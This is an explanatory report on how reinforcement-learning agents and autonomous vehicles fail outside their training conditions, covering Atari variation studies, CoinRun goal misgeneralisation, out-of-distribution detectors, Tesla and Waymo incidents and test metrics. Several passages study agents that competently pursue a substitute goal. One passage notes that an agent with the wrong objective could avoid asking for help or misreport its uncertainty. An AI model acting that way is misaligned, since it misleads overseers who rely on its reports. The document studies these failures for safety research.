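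In Space Invaders, the researchers moved the player's protective shields one pixel to the right, a change people often fail to notice, and DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. With a three-pixel shift, it fell to 475. PPO scored slightly higher than before with the one-pixel shift and lost less than a fifth of its score with the three-pixel shift, so the effect of the same small change can vary greatly between agents.

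An agent that fails at an easier version of a game was not necessarily using a shortcut. In Breakout, PPO scored almost nothing when the paddle and ball were red, but turning all the bricks red did not lower its score. PPO may have had a sound strategy and lost track of the ball because of its new colour. Failing to recognise an object is still a serious weakness, but it doesn't mean that the agent chose its actions for the wrong reasons. The Pong result is stronger evidence of a shortcut because only the opponent's movement changed, not the colour or shape of anything.

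Some variations raised the agents' scores. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106. Freeway had two versions in which every car was stopped, with the cars in different places. In one, M-DQN scored 40 and IMPALA scored 11. In the other, M-DQN scored almost 0 and IMPALA scored 35, so a tester who tried only one version would have picked the wrong agent for the other.

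### How people coped with the same changes

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

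The paper gives two figures for the number of participants, 128 and 134, and 128 has better support. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and the analysis excluded those who stopped playing or had technical problems, leaving 128. The description of the experiment also gives 128. A later passage gives 134 without explaining the difference.

As few as eight people played each game, and individual scores varied widely. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the original and changed versions overlap in nine of the 15 games. The overlap doesn't rule out an improvement in those games, because the same people played both versions, but it makes the size of any improvement uncertain. In Freeway, Kangaroo and four other games, people's scores clearly rose.

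People also had some advantages over the agents. They always played the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice, but tiredness may have hurt their play. They may also have known what to expect, because a sample information page states that all the cars in Freeway have stopped, although the consent form describes the changes as unknown. The agents received no explanation and couldn't learn during the test.

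The human participants were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while many of the agents already played at an expert level. In Pong, people lost the original game by 15 points on average and the easier version by 12, so percentage changes make their adaptation look more impressive than their play. But the difference in starting skill can't explain results such as those in Kangaroo, where beginners scored thousands of points in a safe version of the game and expert agents scored none.

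### Why IMPALA still looked superhuman

IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games from the human study. Yet across the full set of variations, its average stayed above the level of professional game testers. Both results are possible because of how the researchers scaled the scores:

normalised score = (agent − random play) ÷ (expert − random play).

A normalised score of 1 means the agent plays as well as the expert. IMPALA scored far above that in some games before they were changed. In the original Breakout it scored 303 points, against about 30 for the expert and 2 for random play, which gives a normalised score of about 10.5. When the paddle and ball turned red, its score fell by three quarters to 76 points, still about 2.6 times the expert level. An average of such scores can stay above 1 even when the agent does much worse than before in most games.

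When random play's score is subtracted, a higher raw score can also count as a loss. IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 in the original Bowling to 62 in the changed version, but random play scored 90 in the changed version, so this is one of the ten large losses.

It isn't clear why IMPALA held up better than the others. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its network design and the way it collects and learns from data may both have helped. PPO used a simpler, standard network according to the paper's main text, but an IMPALA-style network according to the appendix. If the appendix is right, network design can't be the whole explanation, because PPO's performance fell much more than IMPALA's.

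### Agents that start from objects

An agent that receives a list of objects and their positions shouldn't be affected by a new colour. Blüml and colleagues tested several object-based agents trained with PPO, some using a vector of object properties and others using simplified images that showed only the objects. Colour changes had very little effect on them.

SCoBots, which use decision trees to choose actions from the properties of objects, did best. They lost less than 30 per cent of their score in 9 of the 15 games, and about 20 per cent overall. But changes to the rules or layout still caused large losses in most games for every object-centred agent. An agent that knows exactly where each object is can still learn to rely on the wrong one, for example by following the opponent's paddle in Pong.

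These agents need extra work from their designers, who have to decide what counts as an object in each game. The comparison with ordinary PPO also isn't entirely even, because some of the image-based object agents trained on only 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong objective

The Amidar agent that stood still had lost its ability to play. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes another failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which agents keep their abilities in new conditions but appear to pursue a different objective from the one their reward was meant to teach. This can be harder to notice than a loss of skill because the agent's movements still look competent.

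Their main experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it usually ran past the coin.

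The score alone can hide this failure. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. But a coin in a random place is often on the way to the end, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent of levels. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

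Langosco and colleagues made a similar correction by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this calculation predicted, so it may not have ignored the coin completely, even when training had always placed the coin at the end.

This happens because "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every training level. The agent's data can't distinguish between them, just as training between −3 and 3 couldn't distinguish between the two offices that behaved differently above 3. Which objective the agent learns then depends on the network and the training method. Moving right may be easier to learn than recognising a coin and finding a way to it.

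Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions that this failure requires. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, and some other objective must correlate with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are common, but an agent may still learn the intended objective when both hold.

When just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to go for it in tests. In those training levels, an agent that ran past the coin received less reward than one that collected it, so training could now favour the intended objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level also collected them elsewhere.

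This was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and the agent still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They had learned to navigate well by training on many different mazes, but they had not learned to look for the cheese.

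Sometimes training leaves even the intended objective unclear. In another maze, the target was always a yellow diagonal line. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward favoured neither interpretation.

An agent can also keep pursuing a step that is no longer useful. In one game, an agent earned points by opening chests with keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no use. The agent still usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward without increasing it.

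The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The first had learned to move right, and the second had learned to value a location. An agent's value estimates are therefore not a reliable guide to the objective it acts on.

### Telling a wrong objective from a loss of skill

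Almost any behaviour looks purposeful if an observer is free to invent the purpose. The Amidar agent, for example, could be said to want to stand still. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of what an agent did in the test. One treats it as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as following a fixed rule with no aim:

P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · w(R)

P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · w(d).

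Here τ is the sequence of states and actions, R is a possible reward, d is a possible fixed rule, and w is the weight the observer gives each possibility in advance. The sums run over all the rewards and rules. The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent's test reward is low and P_agent is higher than P_device on average.

Whether an observer sees an objective in an agent's behavior depends on how much weight they give to simple rules. A cart that always moves right fits both the reward "reach the right-hand end" and the rule "always output right", so an observer who gives simple rules a high weight will see no objective in it. It is easier to tell the two apart in CoinRun because the agent has to jump over different obstacles in each level, and no short fixed rule would get it to the end so reliably.

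Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach very bad states, while a loss of skill causes only accidents. Accidents in a heavy vehicle may be serious too, so which failure is more dangerous depends on what the system controls and how capable it is. Goal misgeneralisation is clearly harder to detect. Someone watching the CoinRun agent clear obstacles would see no sign of trouble until it ran past the coin.

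The Pong agent had learned a shortcut for finding the ball, whereas the CoinRun agent had learned a substitute for the objective. The Pong agent followed the wrong paddle, but nothing suggests that it was pursuing anything other than points. More recent work, such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tries to predict which objective an agent will pursue in new conditions. That paper trains agents to seek one object, or first one and then another.

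### Why an empty row can't pursue the wrong goal

A frozen Q-table can't misgeneralise a goal in an unseen state, because it has learned no behaviour there. Suppose the warehouse corridor has ten cells, and the state records the positions of both the cart and the charging dock. The dock is always in cell 10 during training. If someone moves it to cell 3, every state the cart can reach is unseen and has an empty row, so the tie-break rule chooses every action.

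If "right" comes first in the list of actions, the cart drives to cell 10. The table would send it right even if the dock had been in cell 1 throughout training, though a person watching would think the cart had learned to go to the dock's old position.

A table can direct an agent to the wrong goal in states it has visited, as happened when the state recorded only the cart's position and the dock moved to the far left. Adding a rule for unseen states creates the same risk there. With the dock in cell 3, a nearest-neighbour rule copies the action "right" from the closest visited state, which has the cart in the same cell and the dock in cell 10. The cart then travels competently to the wrong end. The same reuse of training would have worked from most of the corridor if the dock had moved only from cell 10 to cell 9.

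### Does incompetence limit the danger?

A forum post, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, raises the possibility that AI systems are safest when their inputs are least like their training data. It builds on an argument by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the objectives people intend. He argues that gradient descent can make part of a model intelligent only if that part is active during training.

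The post conjectures from this that a system too far from its training conditions to keep pursuing the intended objective won't act intelligently either. Such a system could still cause accidents, but if the conjecture holds, it couldn't use its skills against the people who built it.

The empty Q-table fits the conjecture perfectly, since it loses its objective and its competence at once. The Amidar agent that stood still fits it fairly well. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit, because it stopped pursuing the coin but continued to play well. One person who replied on the forum cited goal misgeneralisation as the counterexample, but conceded that the experiments used toy environments. The person who asked the question accepted that such an agent can probably exist.

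The post had suggested that this could happen because a situation can be new as a whole while most of its parts are familiar. In CoinRun, only the coin's position was new. The enemies, gaps and walls looked and behaved as before, so the agent's skills for dealing with them still worked.

Another reply is that although any working part of a model must have been active in training, the same part can keep working elsewhere without serving the same objective. A further reply is that a model relies on many learned regularities, some of which support its skills and others its objective. When conditions change, those that support the objective may fail before the others.

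Christiano's premise about gradient descent can still be true despite these objections. The CoinRun agent's skills all came from training, and no experiment above shows an agent with abilities it had never practised. But ordinary skills, such as steering, climbing or avoiding obstacles, are useful for many objectives. A delivery robot that has learned to cross a town safely can cross it just as safely when heading to the wrong address.

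## How can a system notice that it has left its domain, and what should it do next?

A system can detect that it has left its domain by comparing measurable conditions with its written limits and each input with its training data. The two checks catch different problems, so a system that works in the open world needs both. The right response to an alarm depends largely on how much time is left and whether it is safe to stop.

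### Two checks that can disagree

A domain monitor compares sensor readings with the limits the designers specified. An out-of-distribution detector compares the input with the training data. The two checks can give different results for the military-base vehicle, because it may drive only in daylight at up to 25 mph, but its training data covers 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. and speeds up to 35 mph.

| Conditions on the base | Domain monitor | Out-of-distribution detector |
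|---|---|---|
| Noon, 20 mph | passes | passes |
| 7 a.m. in summer, 20 mph | passes | raises an alarm |
| Noon, 30 mph | raises an alarm | passes |
| Midnight, 40 mph | raises an alarm | raises an alarm |

At seven in the morning it is light, so the monitor raises no alert, but no training image contained such a low sun. At 30 mph the vehicle exceeds its written limit, although its training included that situation many times. Checking both the written limits and the training data can still miss a hazard. If the limits don't mention ice, and black ice looks like wet tarmac, neither check will catch it.

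Chen and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars. They use "operational model scope" for what a model can handle because of its training, and keep "operational design domain" for limits on the outside world.

A domain monitor is easy to build when every limit is a number and the vehicle has a sensor for it. The base vehicle needs only a map position, a clock and a speedometer. A rainfall limit of 2.5 mm per hour is harder to monitor because the vehicle has to measure or infer the rainfall. A reading that hovers around 2.5 would also switch the system on and off repeatedly. Engineers can avoid this by using two thresholds, such as switching the system off at 2.5 and back on only below 2.

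Many domain limits aren't defined numerically. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun argues that existing work neither expresses the domain quantitatively nor offers a general way to monitor learned components. Sun's solution uses failure probabilities from testing in a statistical model that runs in the vehicle, so a warning can reflect how often the learned components failed in similar conditions.

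### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

Most detectors reduce an input to a single score and compare it with a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using familiar inputs held back from training, for example so that 95 per cent of them pass.

The easiest score to compute is output confidence, the probability a classifier gives its top class. If 95 per cent of the held-back images get at least 0.70, the program flags any image below 0.70. A threshold can work even if the score is an inaccurate probability. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, so a threshold of 0.85 separates right from wrong perfectly. He and his collaborators tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models tuned for chat had inaccurate probabilities, but their confidence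 still helped to predict which answers were correct, and was a better predictor in more capable models.

Hein and colleagues proved that a network's confidence can grow with distance from the training data, and when it does, a system can't use low confidence as a warning that it has left its domain. A network that outputs Q-values has no class probabilities, so a developer might use the gap between its two highest Q-values to measure confidence. In the small heating network, this gap was larger for the wrong choice at e = 5 than for the right choice at e = 1, so no minimum gap would flag the wrong choice and accept the right one.

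To measure distance in feature space, the developer runs the training inputs through the network, records the outputs of a late layer (the features) and averages them. In operation, the program computes the same features for each new input and measures how far they are from the average. If the average is (6, 1) and a new input gives (3, 5), the features differ by 3 and 4, so the straight-line distance is √(9 + 16) = 5.

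This treats both features alike, although one may normally vary much more than the other. If the first usually varies by 0.5 and the second by 8, the gap of 3 in the first is six times its usual variation, while the gap of 4 in the second is only half. Mahalanobis distance scales the gaps by how much each feature usually varies, and it also accounts for features that tend to vary together.

Chen and Wang used straight-line distance between features to monitor a network that finds objects in simulated street scenes. They added noise to some images and took others from different simulated towns. Overall, the network's performance fell as this distance rose, and irrelevant pictures of animals stood out clearly. The thesis includes no tests on real roads. The method also depends on what the network has learned to represent. If its late layers discard the faint shine that distinguishes ice from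 water, the two surfaces will have nearly the same features.

The third common score is disagreement among several models. A developer might train five networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Training makes their answers similar on familiar inputs, but they may differ elsewhere. If they predict stopping distances between 30 and 32 metres on one road and between 20 and 70 metres on another, the program flags the second. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

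Agreement doesn't prove that the networks are right. Five networks trained in the clipped heating simulator could all extend the same flat line for heating and produce the same overestimate at e = 5.

### Why near inputs are harder to catch

An input just beyond the training data shares most of its features with familiar inputs, so a detector often scores it in the same range. Suppose a detector's distance scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2. The average score is 10 for familiar inputs, 13 for unfamiliar inputs near the training data and 20 for those far from it. These invented figures give the following detection rates.

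| Threshold | Familiar inputs flagged | Near inputs flagged | Far inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 | 5% | 44% | over 99.9% |
| 11 | 31% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Inputs far outside the domain are easy to catch at either threshold, but catching most of the near ones raises false alarms on almost a third of ordinary inputs.

Plaut and colleagues tested detectors on a subtle change in CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralisation. By the end of training, Plaut's agent collected the coin in about 95 per cent of levels. The test put the coin in a random place and let the agent call a mentor, who then played the rest of the level. The researchers varied how readily each detector triggered a call and compared the average reward with how often the agent called.

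The more elaborate detectors did no better than a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. These included one that measured disagreement among models and another, SVDD, that draws a boundary around the training examples. A simple threshold on the agent's output confidence did better. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new position is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually study.

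Asking for help with a fixed probability at every step also did well. This method ignores the input, but an agent that has run past the coin spends longer in the level and so has more chances to ask. With a probability of 1 per cent per step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps asks in 39 per cent of levels, while one still playing after 500 steps has asked in 99 per cent. Late help is still useful in CoinRun because running to the wrong place does no harm. If the far wall killed the agent, help would often come too late. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

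### Why reinforcement learning needs whole scenarios

For an image classifier, an unfamiliar input can be a picture that belongs to none of its classes. Reinforcement learning has no such classes, and an object that looks new may not change the agent's task. *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (Fraunhofer, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack cubes. A bigger cube and a sphere both look new, but the robot may still be able to stack the cube. A strict visual detector flags both, while a permissive one may accept both.

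One way to avoid judging the agent's abilities is to assume that "everything new is dangerous". The robot then stops for the bigger cube as well as the sphere. Fraunhofer accepts that this is limiting, because it rules out the generalisation that makes a learned system useful.

The opposite problem is an unfamiliar sequence of familiar inputs. Suppose someone crosses the heating controller's wires. At e = 1 the controller chooses to cool, but the next reading is 2. Training contained both readings many times, so a detector that checks each one separately raises no alarm. A detector that checks the state, action and next state together would raise one, because the next reading should have been 0. This kind of detector could also catch black ice, because the car slows less than expected when it brakes. But the car has to brake first, and by then it may be too late.

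False alarms also accumulate over a journey. A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them produces 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring five flagged images in a row would remove many of these, but would delay real alarms by about half a second. It would remove more if the errors were independent, but consecutive images are similar, so the detector tends to make the same mistake on all of them.

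### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when its cameras have poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began to drop radar in mid-2021.

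NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency upgraded its inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, and it listed six further incidents to examine. It is still investigating these concerns and still refers to an "alleged defect".

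Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim. The number of known crashes may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying all of them consistently.

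Detecting poor visibility is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks separately how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, to decide after recognition whether to stay engaged or disengage, to alert the driver after detection, and to disengage after the alert. The agency also asks which conditions the system can't recognise.

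Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second (about 67 mph) recognises fog after one second and alerts the driver half a second later, and the driver then takes 2.5 seconds to look up and brake. The car covers 120 metres in that time and needs another 60 to stop with hard braking on a dry road. It therefore cannot stop before reaching a stationary vehicle 150 metres from where the fog first came into view, although the detector worked and the driver responded.

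### What to do after an alarm

A detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs can't safely trigger an emergency stop every time it flags one. The response has to suit the strength of the evidence and what the machine is doing.

Abstaining works well for a classifier that sorts medical images, because a doctor can look at the ones it declines. Abstaining is harder for a controller, because an overheated office stays too hot if the controller does nothing.

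A system can ask for help without abandoning its task if a person is available and the system can wait. Slowing down gives the person some extra time to respond. Halving a car's speed from 30 to 15 metres a second cuts its braking distance from 60 metres to 15, but it may also surprise the drivers behind.

A system can hand over control only to a person who is awake and understands the situation. NHTSA's letter suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes an October 2026 crash in California after which the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active at impact. If his account is right, an alert that relied on him to respond would have been of little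 use.

A system can also switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. For the office, this could be the hand-written rule "cool above 3 and heat below −3". Engineers can check this rule without relying on the training data, and the learned controller can take over again when the room returns to the trained range. But the rule would fail with the heat pump that reverses above 3. In a vehicle, a backup controller that uses the same fogged cameras as the main one may fail with it.

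A stopped vehicle has no further driving decisions to make, but it has to reach a safe place first. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear from the reports whether the cars stopped as a precaution. The crashes do show how dangerous a stopped car can be in moving traffic.

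### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Stopping can also harm people outside the vehicle. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Some of the taxis blocked junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) also describes cars stopped in the middle of the street, and reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power.

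According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's vehicles are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. But a vehicle sometimes sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

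Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute from cars and normally receives 15. If a power cut doubles that to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each request may be sensible by itself, but the power cut makes the cars all send them at once.

Some of the stopped taxis were also blocking other taxis, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

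Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, returned them to depots in waves, and resumed service on Sunday evening. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it removes some human checks, so the safety of this change depends on how well the vehicles judge those junctions by themselves.

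### Plaut's case for generalisation and caution

In his research agenda, Plaut claims that AI systems in the real world will inevitably meet conditions that differ from training. He supports broader training but argues that it can't include situations that don't yet exist. Better generalisation can't settle every case either. For example, if a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface, nothing in its training data shows whether breaking a vase is bad. A human supervisor could provide that information, but constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and people may respond too slowly. He therefore wants agents to recognise when they are uncertain, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives.

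Learning by trial and error, as R-max does, can't protect an agent from irreversible mistakes. But Plaut and his collaborators proved that an agent can do nearly as well as a mentor if it asks for help in unfamiliar states. Its total shortfall relative to the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than time. If requests grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million.

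The proof assumes that knowledge transfers between similar states and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut calls the second assumption unrealistic. The CoinRun results support him, because detectors often missed a change that mattered.

Another theorem, from 2026, covers an agent without a mentor. At each step the agent either follows its trained policy or uses a safe fallback that always earns zero. It observes the policy's reward only when it follows the policy, so it tries the policy in states close to familiar ones and uses the fallback in very unfamiliar ones. This limits its losses if rewards change gradually as states become less familiar and the fallback is safe everywhere. During San Francisco's power cut, a taxi that stopped in a junction held up everyone behind it, so stopping didn't meet the theorem's assumption of a safe, zero-reward fallback.

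Plaut's team also tested caution in language models that use software tools. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and added an instruction that listed when to quit, such as when the model couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A shorter instruction that only allowed quitting raised safety by 0.17. Another language model assigned the scores, and all the tasks came from one benchmark. The experiment also didn't test a general instruction to be careful, so the gain may not come from quitting.

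Plaut concedes that an agent with the wrong objective could avoid asking for help or misreport its uncertainty. He intends the method as part of training, to make an agent unsure of its objective and therefore willing to ask. He doesn't offer it as a way to catch a deceptive agent after deployment.

### Reasoning about situations nobody designed for

In *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) argue that no fixed response can suit every situation beyond a system's design. They classify these situations by what the system lacks. A car trained at ordinary speeds may have no suitable action at well over 100 mph, although it can still interpret its sensor data. A lane-following system that was never trained on snow receives useful images but lacks the features to interpret them. A vehicle near a volcano may have no sensor that can distinguish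 lava from rock.

One proposal sets out eight requirements for a good response, including surviving the first encounter, acting in time, continuing the original task and improving afterwards. A drone that returns to base whenever something is unfamiliar may survive, but it abandons its task and learns nothing. Its designers must also have guessed correctly which situations should trigger the return. Steering back towards familiar states fails if the way back no longer exists. A robot that makes a new plan and falls back only when a time limit expires comes closer to meeting the requirements, but a fixed limit of ten seconds is too long when a collision is imminent and needlessly short in an empty car park.

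Wray and colleagues propose that an agent should quickly assess general features of its situation, such as how new and urgent it is and how much control the agent has, and use that assessment to choose how to make its decision. The idea comes from psychological theories of how people appraise events. For example, a taxi at a quiet dark junction could wait for confirmation, while one with a fire engine behind it could look for the nearest place to pull over.

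The proposal has no implementation, so the claim that it meets all eight requirements is an untested argument. The proposal also depends on what the agent can observe. If the vehicle's sensors can't distinguish lava from rock, the system will treat the scene as neither new nor urgent, and nothing will trigger a change in how the vehicle drives.

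## What should a test near the edge of the domain measure?

A test near the edge of a design domain should measure how the success rate changes as conditions become more severe, what happens in failed trials, and whether the system detects the problem in time, none of which an average success rate shows.

### Three systems with the same average

Suppose a tester runs three systems at five severity levels and records the percentage of trials in which each succeeds.

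| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| System B | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| System C | 75 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 60 |

Each row is a degradation curve, which gives the success rate at every severity. A buyer who needs at least 80 per cent success can use A up to level 3 and B up to level 2, but can't use C at all. A has the steepest drop between neighbouring levels, at 100 percentage points, compared with 20 for B and 10 for C. At the worst level, C succeeds in 45 per cent of trials, B in 20 per cent and A in none.

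The point of first unacceptable failure is the lowest severity at which success falls below an agreed limit, and changing the limit can move it a lot. With a limit of 50 per cent, A and B both fail at level 4 and C does not fail until level 5, so C moves from worst to best in the ranking. Testers should therefore set the limit before they see the results. They also need enough trials, because if B succeeds in 16 of 20 trials at level 2, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent.

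A plain average also treats all five levels as equally common. Suppose half of all trips take place at level 1, and 25, 15, 7 and 3 per cent at levels 2 to 5. A then succeeds in 90 per cent of trips, B in about 82 per cent and C in about 69 per cent. If the frequencies are reversed, C succeeds in about 51 per cent, B in about 38 per cent and A in 25 per cent. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) weight all severities equally but suggest giving heavy snow more weight for a system that will work in the Arctic. A tester who publishes the whole curve lets readers apply their own weights.

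### What happens in the trials that fail

Each of the three systems fails in 40 per cent of trials. Suppose system B recognises three quarters of its failures in time and hands over to a person. Undetected failures then fall from 40 to 10 per cent of trials, and another 30 per cent end in a handover. B's curve stays the same, because a handover doesn't count as a completed trial.

To measure harm, the tester records how each failed trial ended, such as in a roadside stop, a blocked junction or a collision. Combining these outcomes into one score requires weights, and the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose a rival to B has 8 undetected failures per 100 trials but hands over in 80. If an undetected failure is ten times as bad as a handover, B scores 130 and the rival 160, so B does less harm. If it is a hundred times as bad, B scores 1,030 and the rival 880, so the rival does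 less harm. The tester should therefore report the separate counts beside any total.

The missed-alarm rate is the share of failures that come without an alarm, which for B is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful trials in which the system raises an alarm. If B hands over in a tenth of these, its success rate drops from 60 to 54 per cent. The tester can find out which trials would have succeeded by repeating them with the handover switched off, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a public road.

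When all five levels are equally common, 30 of B's 36 handovers per 100 trials (83 per cent) are necessary. If half of all trips are at level 1, as in the first set of frequencies above, the share falls to 62 per cent, because B never fails at level 1 and every handover there is a false alarm.

*Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020) recommends measuring how often outside events, such as a freak snowstorm in Las Vegas, force a vehicle out of its domain, and what share of these exits the vehicle detects. On the road, investigators may discover missed exits only when they look for the cause of an incident, so a fleet with few incidents could still be missing many exits. In a test, the tester creates each exit and knows the total. Exits and failures need separate counts, because a vehicle can leave its domain and still drive well. Frequent failures inside the domain can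 also mean that its description leaves something out, such as cobblestones or, near a military base, large groups of runners in formation.

Time to fallback runs from the moment a fallback becomes necessary until the vehicle has stopped safely or a person is in control. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the stages of this delay separately. The tester should report the share of fallbacks completed in the time available, because here too an average can mislead. Suppose nine in ten of B's handovers take 2 seconds and the rest take 8, for an average of 2.6 seconds. If each handover must finish within 5 seconds, 3 of the 30 necessary handovers come too late, and harmful failures rise from 10 to 13 per cent of trials.

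Recovery is the return to normal performance once conditions are normal again. To measure it, the tester raises the severity, lowers it again and records how long the system takes to recover. A camera system that loses sight of a car in fog may find it again as soon as the fog clears. The heating table may never recover, because by sunset the office is too hot for any trained row to apply. Some delay can be deliberate, as when a system switches off at one rainfall level and switches back on only at a lower one.

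At each severity, the tester should report the signed error in the system's own estimate of success. This is the system's confidence minus its actual success rate, or its predicted reward minus the reward it collects. If B always reports 60 per cent confidence, its average error is zero, but its confidence is 40 points too low at level 1 and 40 points too high at level 5. The Amidar agent's value estimates were likewise most inflated where it performed worst.

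Finally, the tester should check whether the system still pursues the intended objective. This requires trials in which that objective and a likely substitute lead to different behaviour, such as game levels where the coin is away from the end. The tester should measure how much more often the system reaches the intended target than it would by accident, as in the CoinRun experiments. Skills such as clearing obstacles should be scored separately, because otherwise a competent system with the wrong objective will look as if it has lost its skills.

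### Telling an empty row from a confident wrong answer

The heating controllers show which of these measures distinguish a table's sudden failure from a network's confident mistake. Each degree above target is one severity level, and a trial succeeds if the controller brings the room back to its target temperature. There is no upper limit on how hot the room can get.

| Measure | Q-table | Small network |
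|---|---|---|
| Success from e = 1 to e = 5 (%) | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 |
| First failure | e = 4 | e = 5 |
| Steepest drop | 100 points | 100 points |
| Estimated future reward at first failure | 0 | −5.61 |
| Actual future reward there | −140 | −150 |
| Lead of the chosen action | 0 (a tie) | 1.09 |

The table's curve is identical to system A's, and the network's curve has the same shape one degree further out. Both overestimate their future reward by about 140, and neither recovers, so none of these measures distinguishes the table from the network.

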